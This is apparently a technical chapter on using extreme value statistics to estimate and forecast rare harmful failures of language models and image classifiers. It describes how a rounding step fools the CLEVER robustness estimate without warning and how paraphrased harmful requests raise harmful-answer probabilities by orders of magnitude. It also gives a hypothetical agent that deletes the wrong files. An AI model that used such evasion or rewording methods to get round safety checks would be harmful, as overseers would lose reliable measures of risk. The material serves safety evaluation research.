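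This is fair evidence that these two reward models had light tails, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. It is weaker evidence about the errors, because a light-tailed reward usually, but not always, means a light-tailed error. An estimate of ξ near zero wouldn't show that a tail is light either. The theorem counts a tail as heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and the log-normal distribution meets that definition even though its ξ is zero.

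### Five checks before comparing two tails

In the preprint *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (June 2026) asked whether ξ provides information about language models that averages don't. Four open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each continued 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings. The classifier Detoxify then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic.

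Zhou looked for two models with equivalent averages but different tail indices. Such a pair had to pass five checks:

1. The mean scores are equivalent within a margin set in advance.
2. The averages over the worst tenth of answers are equivalent in the same sense, with a wider margin.
3. Each model has enough exceedances, at least 500 by default.
4. The exceedances are compatible with a generalised Pareto distribution, according to the Anderson-Darling test (p > 0.05).
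5. Each model's estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points, for example from the 97th percentile of scores to the 95th or 99th.

A pair that passed would count as different only if the 95% intervals for ξ didn't overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10. Zhou fixed these rules before the main runs. The third, fourth and fifth checks each caught a result that could have been mistaken for a discovery.

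### How many exceedances a comparison needs

In a pilot, Zhou added random noise to the internal representation of the prompt in a Qwen model and ran 2,000 prompts with and without it. The estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97, as if the noise had made extreme toxicity much more common. The exceedances fitted the generalised Pareto distribution well in both conditions. But with a threshold at the 95th percentile, each estimate used only 100 exceedances. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009 instead of 0.28.

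The standard error of ξ is approximately $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ exceedances, if ξ is above −0.5. For the difference between two models, it is $(1+\xi)\sqrt{2/n}$, which is about 0.26 for the pilot. The difference of 0.28 was therefore only slightly more than one standard error, and the pilot's intervals for the two estimates overlapped widely.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta\xi$ at the 5% level, each model needs

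$$n \ge \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2}$$

exceedances. For a difference of 0.10 with ξ near 0, this gives $2 \times 7.84 / 0.01 = 1{,}568$, or about 1,570. With ξ near 0.9, the factor $(1+\xi)^2$ is 3.61, and the requirement rises to about 5,660. Only one answer in 20 passes the 95th percentile, so the study would need about 31,400 prompts per model in the first case and 113,000 in the second.

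Zhou used the formula with ξ = 0 to calculate the sample size of 30,000 prompts, but the estimates of ξ in the noise experiment were near 0.9. With ξ that high and 1,500 exceedances, the 95% interval around the difference of 0.009 runs from about −0.13 to 0.15. The larger run therefore rules out an effect of 0.28 but not one of 0.10.

Zhou's rule for declaring a difference is also stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with known tails, it detected a true difference of 0.10 at most 46% of the time, because the rule requires an estimated difference of at least 0.10 and about half of the estimates fall below that. It detected a difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials with 1,500 exceedances. When there was no difference, it gave false positives in at most 4% of trials.

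### A heavy tail that came from the scale

On the full set of prompts, all four models seemed to have very heavy tails, with estimates of ξ between 0.91 and 1.21 at the 95th percentile threshold. But a Detoxify score is a probability, so its tail can't extend past 1. The Anderson-Darling test rejected the fit for three of the four models. Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile changed the estimate for Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, from 1.21 to −1.01.

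Zhou then converted each score $s$ to its log-odds, or logit, $s' = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$, which has no upper limit. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. At the 99th percentile, the estimates were now between −0.18 and 0.00, and all four models passed the test of fit.

Zhou attributes the false heavy tails to the upper bound. The bound explains the −1.01 well, because 14% of Mistral-Nemo's scores above that threshold were higher than 0.9, and scores that pile up against a limit push the estimate towards −1. The large positive values probably have another cause. Most scores were tiny, with a mean of about 0.003 for the Qwen model, and a small probability is almost equal to $e^{s'}$. If the logits have an exponential tail with scale σ, then

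$$P(s > x) \approx P(s' > \log x) \propto x^{-1/\sigma}$$

which is a heavy tail with index σ until the scores approach 1. The same answers can therefore have ξ near 0.9 on one scale and near 0 on another, so a claim that a model's toxicity is heavy-tailed is incomplete without the scale.

Changing the scale also can't recover differences in harm that the scores don't capture. Detoxify gave scores between 0.995 and 0.998 to a fictional murder threat, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument. The shape of the tail at such high scores reflects how the classifier saturates and depends little on how harmful the answers are.

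Removing the upper bound doesn't guarantee a good fit. Zhou also scored each answer by how improbable it was under another language model, a measure with no upper bound. The test of fit rejected every model at every threshold tried. Many of the highest scores belonged to odd material such as fragments of JavaScript, so the tail seems to mix several kinds of text that no single curve describes.

### One threshold out of five

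Zhou used the logits to compare all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. One of the 30 comparisons passed the first four checks and met both criteria for a difference. At the 97th percentile, the Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model differed in ξ by 0.139, and their intervals didn't overlap. A researcher who tried only that threshold, or tried all five and reported only the best result, would have reported a difference.

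This pair failed the fifth check because the Qwen estimate wasn't stable. Zhou writes that it moved by more than 0.05 at both the 95th and the 99th percentile. The published values for the 97th and 99th, 0.008 and −0.004, differ by only 0.012, but a failure at the 95th is enough to reject the pair.

Zhou based the final verdict on the 99th percentile, where the same two models were the only pair with equivalent averages. Their tail-shape estimates differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals, so the study found no pair with different tails. Zhou acknowledges choosing this threshold after seeing the data. It also leaves only 300 of 30,000 answers, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500, and the stability check requires raising it by two percentage points, which is impossible from the 99th percentile. By the sample-size formula, 300 exceedances are enough to reliably detect only differences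 of about 0.22 or more, so the verdict is weak evidence that the two tails have the same shape.

The case for the checks is stronger, because they have caught false discoveries. But nobody has yet shown that a genuine difference in real data from language models passes them.

### An earlier case from image classifiers

Researchers had a similar dispute about a robustness score for image classifiers. A small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Attacks search for such changes and find some of them, but a failed attack doesn't show that none exists. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates, without running an attack, the size of the smallest change that could make the classifier mislabel a picture.

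Let $g$ be the classifier's lead for its chosen label over another label. If the lead can't fall by more than $L$ per unit of change to the picture, no change smaller than $g/L$ can reverse it. With a lead of 2 and $L = 4$, for example, no change smaller than 0.5 can reverse the lead. Here $L$ is the steepest slope of the lead near the picture. Nobody can check every point, so CLEVER measures the slope at 1,024 random points, keeps the steepest, and repeats this 500 times. It then fits an extreme value distribution with a negative tail index to the 500 maxima and uses the distribution's upper end point as its estimate of $L$.

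The fit passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly all pictures. But for Inception-v3, one of the networks tested, an attack succeeded with a change smaller than the CLEVER score on 15 to 25% of pictures, depending on the target label. No attack can succeed with a change smaller than a true lower bound, so the score was too high for those pictures. The gap between the score and the attack's change was usually small, and for two other networks such cases made up at most 4% of pictures.

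Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, made the CLEVER score fail completely by adding a step that rounds each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The network is about as easy to fool as before, but its output is now a staircase that is flat almost everywhere. The slope at the random points is therefore zero, and the score is as high as it can be. Replacing the jumps with extremely narrow ramps satisfies the theory's requirement of a finite slope, but the random points still almost never land on a ramp. Goodfellow concluded that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and stressed that CLEVER gives no warning when it fails.

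Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can compute slopes as if the rounding step changed nothing. With this correction, rounding the colours of 100 pictures lowered the average score for the easiest wrong label from 0.142 to 0.102, instead of inflating it. They concluded that this remedied the concern. The correction works when the designer knows about the step that flattens the slopes, but Goodfellow had already allowed for that case. He was worried about users who don't know that anything has flattened the slopes, and the reply gives these users no general way to find out.

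Later work compared CLEVER with more reliable methods on small networks. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, found that CLEVER's estimate of $L$ was 37% too low on average for networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, and 28% too high for networks trained on artificial data. An estimate 37% too low makes the safe distance look about 59% larger than it is. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), the average error was only about −1%. But at one point in a network's training, CLEVER estimated $L$ at around 127, when its estimates at all other points were below 4, and the mistake was discovered only by comparing CLEVER with a method that guarantees its bounds.

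### Training a model so that forecasts work

The same problem of unseen extremes affects forecasts of rare failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (May 2026), Schwarzer and Niekum tested the straight-line forecast of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

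A line fitted to the highest scores can predict badly for three reasons. The highest scores in a small sample are noisy, whatever the model. The tail may curve, and if it is heavier than exponential, the line will underestimate the extremes. The evaluation may also lack a rare kind of prompt that appears after release. The line then describes only the common kinds, and a better method of fitting it can't correct for the missing prompts.

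Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small part to represent the evaluation and a large part to represent use after release. They fitted the line to the small part, measured its squared error on the highest scores in the large part, and adjusted the model to reduce that error.

Reducing the forecast error does not in itself favour safety, since a model that fails often can be perfectly predictable. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Training on the forecast error, without a safeguard and with a fixed split of the prompts, cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password on new prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore has a safeguard that blocks any adjustment aimed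 at raising a prompt's risk score.

With the safeguard, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. Both kinds of training reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid with occasional traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14 with the safeguard and 15 with ordinary reward training, and the agent's worst result improved somewhat more with the safeguard.

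The main method clearly lowered the measured risk, but the factor of 60 overstates how much easier it made the risk to forecast. Pushing all the log-probabilities down and closer together shrinks the forecast error even if the tail is no straighter. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a harder version of the password game, where the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. When they rescaled the trained model's scores to undo the compression, the squared error was five times as large as the original model's.

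A gentler version of the training limits both the compression and any movement away from the original scores. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. After the same rescaling, the factors were 3.5 and 3.2, so most of this gain came from a more predictable tail. The highest risk also fell, typically by a factor of about 400 in the game and 50 on the toxic prompts. The training hardly changed how the model answered ordinary prompts.

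These risk scores measure only the first token of a reply, so a model could lower them by leaking the password later. In 8,064 full replies from a 4-billion-parameter model, the password appeared 388 times before training with the main method and never after it. That is good evidence against delayed leaks, but zero leaks in 8,064 replies can only show that the leak rate on such prompts is below about 0.04%, which can't confirm a reduction of 40 orders of magnitude. The training also needs many scored examples of the inputs the model will receive after release. All the tests used kinds of prompt that had appeared in training, so a new kind of attack could still fall far above the line.

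### What to show with a tail estimate

An analyst who reports a tail index, or a forecast that depends on one, should include the following:

- A histogram of the raw scores, with the share close to any upper limit, and a few of the highest-scoring answers. If the scores are probabilities, she should fit the tail to their logits or to another scale without a limit, and say which.
- A plot of ξ against the threshold, with intervals and the number of exceedances at each point. A trustworthy estimate stays roughly level over a range of thresholds.
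- A plot of the observed exceedances against those the fitted distribution predicts, along with the result of a goodness-of-fit test. Points that bend away from the diagonal at the top matter most, because the extrapolation starts there.
- The sample-size calculation, using the value of ξ found in the data. If she planned for ξ = 0 and found 0.9, the study is too small by a factor of 3.6.
- The mean, the average over the worst tenth and ξ for every model, with the number of pairs and thresholds she compared. If the first two already separate the models, ξ may add little.
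- For a forecast, a test on held-out data. She can fit the tail to a small random part of the prompts, compare the forecast with the highest scores in the rest, and repeat this over many splits. Leaving out one kind of prompt at a time from the part she fits shows how far the forecast would have missed if the evaluation had lacked that kind.

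## Finding what causes the rare failures

A change to a model can leave its average failure rate alone and still make its worst cases much worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every query has an elicitation probability $p$ of 0.001 under a developer's old system prompt. Under the new one, 99.9% of queries have $p$ = 0.0001 and the other 0.1% have $p$ = 0.9. The average is then

$$0.999 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9 \approx 0.001$$

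so a randomised trial that put each query to the model once would find practically no difference. But the worst of 10,000 queries has $p$ = 0.001 under the old prompt and almost certainly 0.9 under the new one. The chance that 10,000 queries include none of the bad ones is only $0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005$.

Statistical methods for effects like this one are recent. *Causality and extremes* (Chavez-Demoulin and Mhalla, 2024) notes that causal inference and extreme value theory had mostly developed separately. The methods that combine them come largely from work on rivers, rainfall and wages, so a researcher has to check whether their assumptions hold for a language model.

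### The effect on an extreme quantile

The $\tau$-quantile of an outcome is the value that a share $\tau$ of units don't exceed. The quantile treatment effect is the difference between this value with the treatment and without it:

$$\delta(\tau) = q_1(\tau) - q_0(\tau)$$

In the example, the new prompt lowers the median $p$ by 0.0009 and raises the 99.95th percentile by 0.899. The effect at quantile level $\tau$ is extremal if $\tau$ is so close to 1 that the data contain few or no values beyond that quantile.

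Individual effects can cancel out in this quantity, just as they can in an average effect. If another new prompt fixed every bad query and broke an equal number of good ones, $\delta(\tau)$ would be zero at every level.

### The causal Hill estimator

Deuber, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, developed a method for quantiles beyond the range of the data. It assumes that the outcome has a heavy tail ($\xi > 0$) with and without the treatment. A quantile that the data can support then predicts a more extreme one:

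$$q(1-p_n) \approx q(1-t)\left(\frac{t}{p_n}\right)^{\xi}$$

where $t$ is a small share, such as 1%, and $p_n$ is a smaller one. For example, suppose that 1% of an agent's tasks cost more than \$10, with or without a new planning mode. If $\xi$ is 0.25 without the mode and 0.5 with it, the 1-in-10,000 task costs about \$32 without it and \$100 with it.

The usual way to estimate $\xi$ for a heavy tail is the Hill estimator, which averages $\log(Y/q)$ over the values $Y$ that pass the threshold $q$. In a log where nobody randomised the treatment, these values come from an unrepresentative mix of units. The causal Hill estimator corrects the mix by weighting:

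$$\hat{\xi}_1 = \frac{1}{nt}\sum_{i:\,Y_i > \hat{q}_1} \frac{A_i}{\hat{m}(X_i)}\,\log\frac{Y_i}{\hat{q}_1}$$

Here $A_i$ is 1 for treated units, $\hat{m}(X_i)$ is the estimated probability of treatment given the background variables $X_i$, and $\hat{q}_1$ is the threshold, estimated with the same weights. The version for untreated units replaces $A_i/\hat{m}$ with $(1-A_i)/(1-\hat{m})$.

Suppose half of 2,000 tasks are hard, and users turn on the planning mode for 80% of the hard tasks and 20% of the easy ones. Ten tasks in this mode cost more than \$10. Eight of them are hard, with an average log-excess of 0.6, and two are easy, with an average of 0.2. The plain Hill estimate is 0.52. If we weight each hard task by $1/0.8$ and each easy one by $1/0.2$, the two groups have equal influence and the estimate is 0.40. This lowers the forecast cost of the 1-in-10,000 task from about \$110 to \$63.

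The method requires that the background variables include every confounder and that every kind of unit has some chance of receiving each treatment. The tails must also approach a power law quickly enough to keep the bias small. If the chances of treatment stay away from 0 and 1, confounding can multiply the number of extreme cases by only a limited factor, so it can't change the tail index in the limit of infinitely high thresholds. It can still distort the estimate at a threshold low enough to have data above it, as it did here.

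In simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 observations, Deuber and colleagues' 90% intervals contained the true effect about 90% of the time. They also applied the method to the wages of 805 American men, 432 of whom had gone to college. In a sample of that size, the expected number of men earning more than the 99.9th percentile is only 0.8, so an estimate there depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. The estimated effect of college was positive and grew towards the top of the wage distribution, but an unmeasured confounder could account for some of it.

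If a developer assigns a treatment by a fair coin, every unit has a 0.5 probability of treatment, so the weights are all equal and she can use the ordinary Hill estimator in each arm. Randomisation removes the confounding, but the estimator is still valid only if the tail is heavy.

### Tails that aren't heavy

Li and Castro-Camilo (2026), in *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects*, replace the power law with the generalised Pareto distribution, which also allows exponential-like and bounded tails. Above a threshold $u$ that a share $t$ of values pass, the quantile is

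$$q(1-p_n) = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{t}{p_n}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

The method builds this tail into an equation that combines information from all quantile levels, instead of relying on the few observations near the target. It requires the same causal assumptions as the causal Hill estimator, and a continuous outcome whose density falls steadily in the upper tail. It needs no weights in a randomised experiment.

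The gain was largest where the data lacked the heavy tails that the causal Hill estimator assumes. With 1,000 normally distributed observations, the mean squared error for the effect at the 1-in-1,000 quantile was 8.3, compared with 163 for the causal Hill estimator. The causal Hill intervals also contained the true effect far too rarely in two of the three designs without heavy tails.

These simulations may not include a bounded tail, the case that matters for probabilities. Li and Castro-Camilo describe one design as bounded but say it uses a Weibull distribution, which in its ordinary form has a tail index of zero and no upper limit. Their theorems also assume that the quantile level stays fixed as the sample grows, so the simulations are better evidence for quantiles beyond the data.

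*Treatment Effects in Extreme Regimes* (Aloui, Hasan and colleagues, 2023) defines a treatment's effect as the difference between the tail indices with and without it, $\xi_1 - \xi_0$. In the paper's example, a drug lowers the average severity of a side effect by about 0.37 but raises the tail index from 0.1 to 0.2. A positive difference means that the treatment produces more values above any sufficiently high level, but the difference doesn't show how high that level is. For instance, suppose the share of exceedances larger than $y$ is $e^{-y/2}$ without a treatment and $(1+y)^{-2}$ with it. The treatment has the heavier tail, yet it produces only a third as many exceedances above 5 (2.8% against 8.2%). Above 20, it produces about 50 times as many. A developer who cares about values above 5 should therefore estimate the effect at that level.

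### Choosing an outcome

An elicitation probability can't exceed 1, so it can't have a heavy tail, and the causal Hill estimator doesn't apply to it directly. The estimator also doesn't work on the scores $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, because it takes logarithms and many of the scores are negative. Adding a constant to make them positive would change the estimate. For example, with a threshold of 10, values of 20 and 40 give an estimate of 1.04, but adding 100 to all three numbers reduces it to 0.16.

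A better transformation is $V = e^{\psi} = -1/\log p$, which has a heavy tail if the scores have an exponential one, as Jones and colleagues assumed for their forecasts. A researcher can therefore use the causal Hill estimator on $V$ and convert the quantiles back with $p = e^{-1/V}$. The Hill estimate for $V$ is the average amount by which the scores above the threshold exceed it. The results are only as reliable as the assumption of an exponential tail, which she still has to check.

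Cost and length suit methods that need a heavy tail better, but they usually have limits too. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are longer than 8,000 tokens and that $\xi$ = 0.5. The formula predicts 80,000 tokens for the 1-in-10,000 answer, which is impossible if the service stops every answer at 32,000. The formula can still estimate the share of answers that reach the limit, here 1 in 1,600, and a treatment's effect on that share.

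Token counts are also whole numbers. Aloui and colleagues exclude some distributions of counts, including the geometric distribution, which answer lengths follow if the model has the same chance of stopping after every token. For answers thousands of tokens long, the steps between whole numbers are too small to matter much in practice.

### Causes of extremes in a log

Sometimes a researcher has two continuous measurements and doesn't know which, if either, influences the other. For example, an agent's log might record how much text the agent reads and writes in each task. If both amounts are occasionally enormous, reading more may cause the agent to write more, or large tasks may cause both.

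Pasche, Chavez-Demoulin and Davison (2021), in *Causal Modelling of Heavy-Tailed Variables and Confounders with Application to River Flow*, build on a measure called the causal tail coefficient:

$$\Gamma_{12} = \lim_{u \to 1} E[F_2(X_2) \mid F_1(X_1) > u]$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ convert each value to its rank between 0 and 1. The coefficient is the average rank of $X_2$ when $X_1$ is extreme. A flood upstream always raises the river downstream, but a flood downstream may have come from another tributary. Comparing the two directions can therefore reveal the causal structure:

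| Relationship | $\Gamma_{12}$ | $\Gamma_{21}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | 1 | Between 0.5 and 1 |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | Between 0.5 and 1 | 1 |
| Only a common cause | Between 0.5 and 1 | Between 0.5 and 1 |
| No causal link | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If $X_2$ equals $X_1$ plus independent noise with the same heavy tail, half of the extremes in $X_2$ come from $X_1$. Then $\Gamma_{12}$ is 1 and $\Gamma_{21}$ is 0.75.

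The table assumes that all effects are linear and positive, and that the independent noise in every variable, including hidden ones, has a similarly heavy tail. In theory, the table then holds even when there is a hidden common cause. But with limited data, an estimate of 0.95 could mean either direct causation or a strong common cause. Pasche and colleagues reduce this problem for a known confounder by ranking each value relative to what is usual at that level of the confounder. If only the confounder links the two variables, the coefficient falls to 0.5. Adjusting for rainfall this way let them draw conclusions about most pairs of 68 Swiss river stations.

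The coefficients can mislead if the tails are not comparable. Leimenstoll and Schienle (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes Under General Conditions* that a hidden confounder with a sufficiently heavy tail can produce the same pattern as direct causation. Even without a confounder, both coefficients equal 1 if $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and the noise in $X_2$ has the lighter tail, so they don't show which variable is the cause. In the agent's log, the size of the task could easily have a heavier tail than anything else. Leimenstoll and Schienle's method can still recover the causal structure if the log contains a suitable proxy for the confounder, such as the number of files in the task.

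*Extreme proxies for causal identification* (Bodik and Thams, 2026) uses a proxy to select the most informative cases. Suppose the agent reads $T$ tokens and then writes $Y = \beta T + R$ tokens, where $R$ depends on the task. The method keeps the cases in which $T$ is extreme but the proxy is ordinary, which suggests that the task isn't extreme either. If $R$ is at most 5,000 in these cases, $Y/T$ can differ from $\beta$ by up to 0.5 when $T$ is 10,000, but only by up to 0.005 when $T$ is a million. The method requires a linear effect and heavy tails. Any limit on how much the agent can read also limits how small the error can become.

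A researcher who controls the agent can avoid all these assumptions about confounders by randomly varying how much text it has to read.

### Reading only the failures

When failures are rare, investigators naturally study the failed transcripts and ignore the rest. This can create relationships that don't exist. Suppose that an agent deletes the wrong files whenever its instructions are ambiguous or a tool returns an error. Each happens in 10% of runs, independently of the other. In 10,000 runs, the expected counts are:

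| | Tool error | No tool error |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | 100 failures | 900 failures |
| Clear instructions | 900 failures | 8,100 successes |

Among the 1,900 failures, a tool error occurred in 10% of runs with ambiguous instructions and in all runs with clear ones. The correlation between ambiguous instructions and tool errors is −0.9 in these failures but zero across all runs. An investigator who saw only the failures might conclude that clear instructions cause tool errors. Statisticians call this collider bias, and it arises here because ambiguous instructions and tool errors both cause failures, and the investigator sees only failures. A judge model that flags transcripts for either of two reasons can produce the same false relationship between those reasons in the flagged transcripts.

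Failed transcripts alone also can't show how much a feature raises the risk. If half of 100 failures had ambiguous instructions, the investigator needs to know how common such instructions are in successful runs. Suppose they occur in 10 of 100 successful runs chosen at random. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{50/50}{10/90} = 9$$

Because failures are rare, an odds ratio of about nine means that runs with ambiguous instructions fail about nine times as often as runs with clear ones. The comparison doesn't require reading every success, but it doesn't show that ambiguity causes the failures, since people who write ambiguous instructions may also set harder tasks. To estimate causal effects, the investigator could randomly assign clear or ambiguous wording to the same tasks and randomly insert tool errors.

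### How much a rewording can change the risk

Angell and colleagues provide the closest evidence that a small edit can change the risk of a rare failure. They had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without designing them to elicit compliance, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. The table gives their results for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

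| Model | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.0000009 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000001 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

For Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, the most harmful paraphrase asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". The probabilities for these paraphrases are the highest of 25 estimates, so they overstate the effect of a typical paraphrase and are more likely to be too high by chance. However, ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. The tiny probabilities for the originals are less certain, because importance sampling may have missed some ways of giving a harmful answer. An original with a probability of 0.0003 would still give no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples about 5% of the time. But even from 0.0003, a rise to 0.28 would be more than 900-fold.

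This is strong evidence that wording affects the risk of individual requests, so a study of a new system prompt needs a paraphrase of the old one as a baseline. Paraphrasing a whole population of requests might not make the tail worse, though, because some requests could become safer as others became more dangerous.

### A randomised comparison of two tails

No published study seems to estimate an extreme quantile of a language model's risk under randomised conditions and give an interval for the difference. Zhou's experiment with internal noise came close, because it compared the tail index of toxicity scores with and without an intervention. Schwarzer and Niekum compared the highest risks before and after training.

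A developer could run such a study with existing methods:

1. Define the estimand, such as the new system prompt's effect on $p$ for the 1-in-100,000 query in a stated population.
2. Draw queries at random from that population and run each one under the old prompt, the new prompt and a paraphrase of the old prompt, in random order and with separate conversations.
3. Estimate $p$ for every query in each arm with the same judge and the same number of samples, using importance sampling if she has access to the model's weights.
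4. Fit the tail of the scores separately in each arm and check both fits.
5. Calculate the difference between the extreme quantiles. For the interval, redraw the queries many times, keeping each query's results from all arms together, and repeat the fit each time.

The third step needs care because noise can create a tail in the estimates. In the example at the start of this section, every query had $p$ = 0.001 under the old prompt. If the developer took 500 ordinary samples for each of 10,000 queries, there would be an 82% chance that at least one query failed five times or more. Its estimated $p$ would then be 0.01 or higher, at least ten times the true value. More samples reduce the problem. She can also take fresh samples for the queries with the highest estimates to see how much chance had raised those estimates.

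Suppose that she tests 30,000 queries and fits the tail to the top 1%, which leaves 300 in each arm. The threshold is $p$ = 0.001 in both, and the scores pass it by an average of 0.176 under the old prompt and 0.25 under the new one (again with invented numbers). If both tails are exponential, the quantiles are:

| Query | Old prompt | New prompt | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
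| 1 in 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

If we treat the arms as independent, the 95% interval for the last effect runs from about 0.08 to 0.24. Running the same queries in both arms would probably narrow it.

That interval assumes that both tail indices are exactly zero. If the index were 0.05 under the old prompt and −0.05 under the new one, with the same threshold and scale, both quantiles would be about 0.20 and the effect would disappear. With 300 exceedances per arm, the developer couldn't reliably detect such a small difference between the indices. She should therefore also report an interval that allows the tail index $\xi$ to vary. She may find that she can draw a firm conclusion only about a less extreme quantile, such as the 1-in-1,000 query.

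The experiment requires 45 million responses, because each of the 30,000 queries needs 500 samples in each of three arms. Using the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as the outcome, as Jones and colleagues usually did, would take much less computation. But the new prompt might change how the model words a harmful answer without changing how often it gives one, and this outcome would count the change in wording as an effect.
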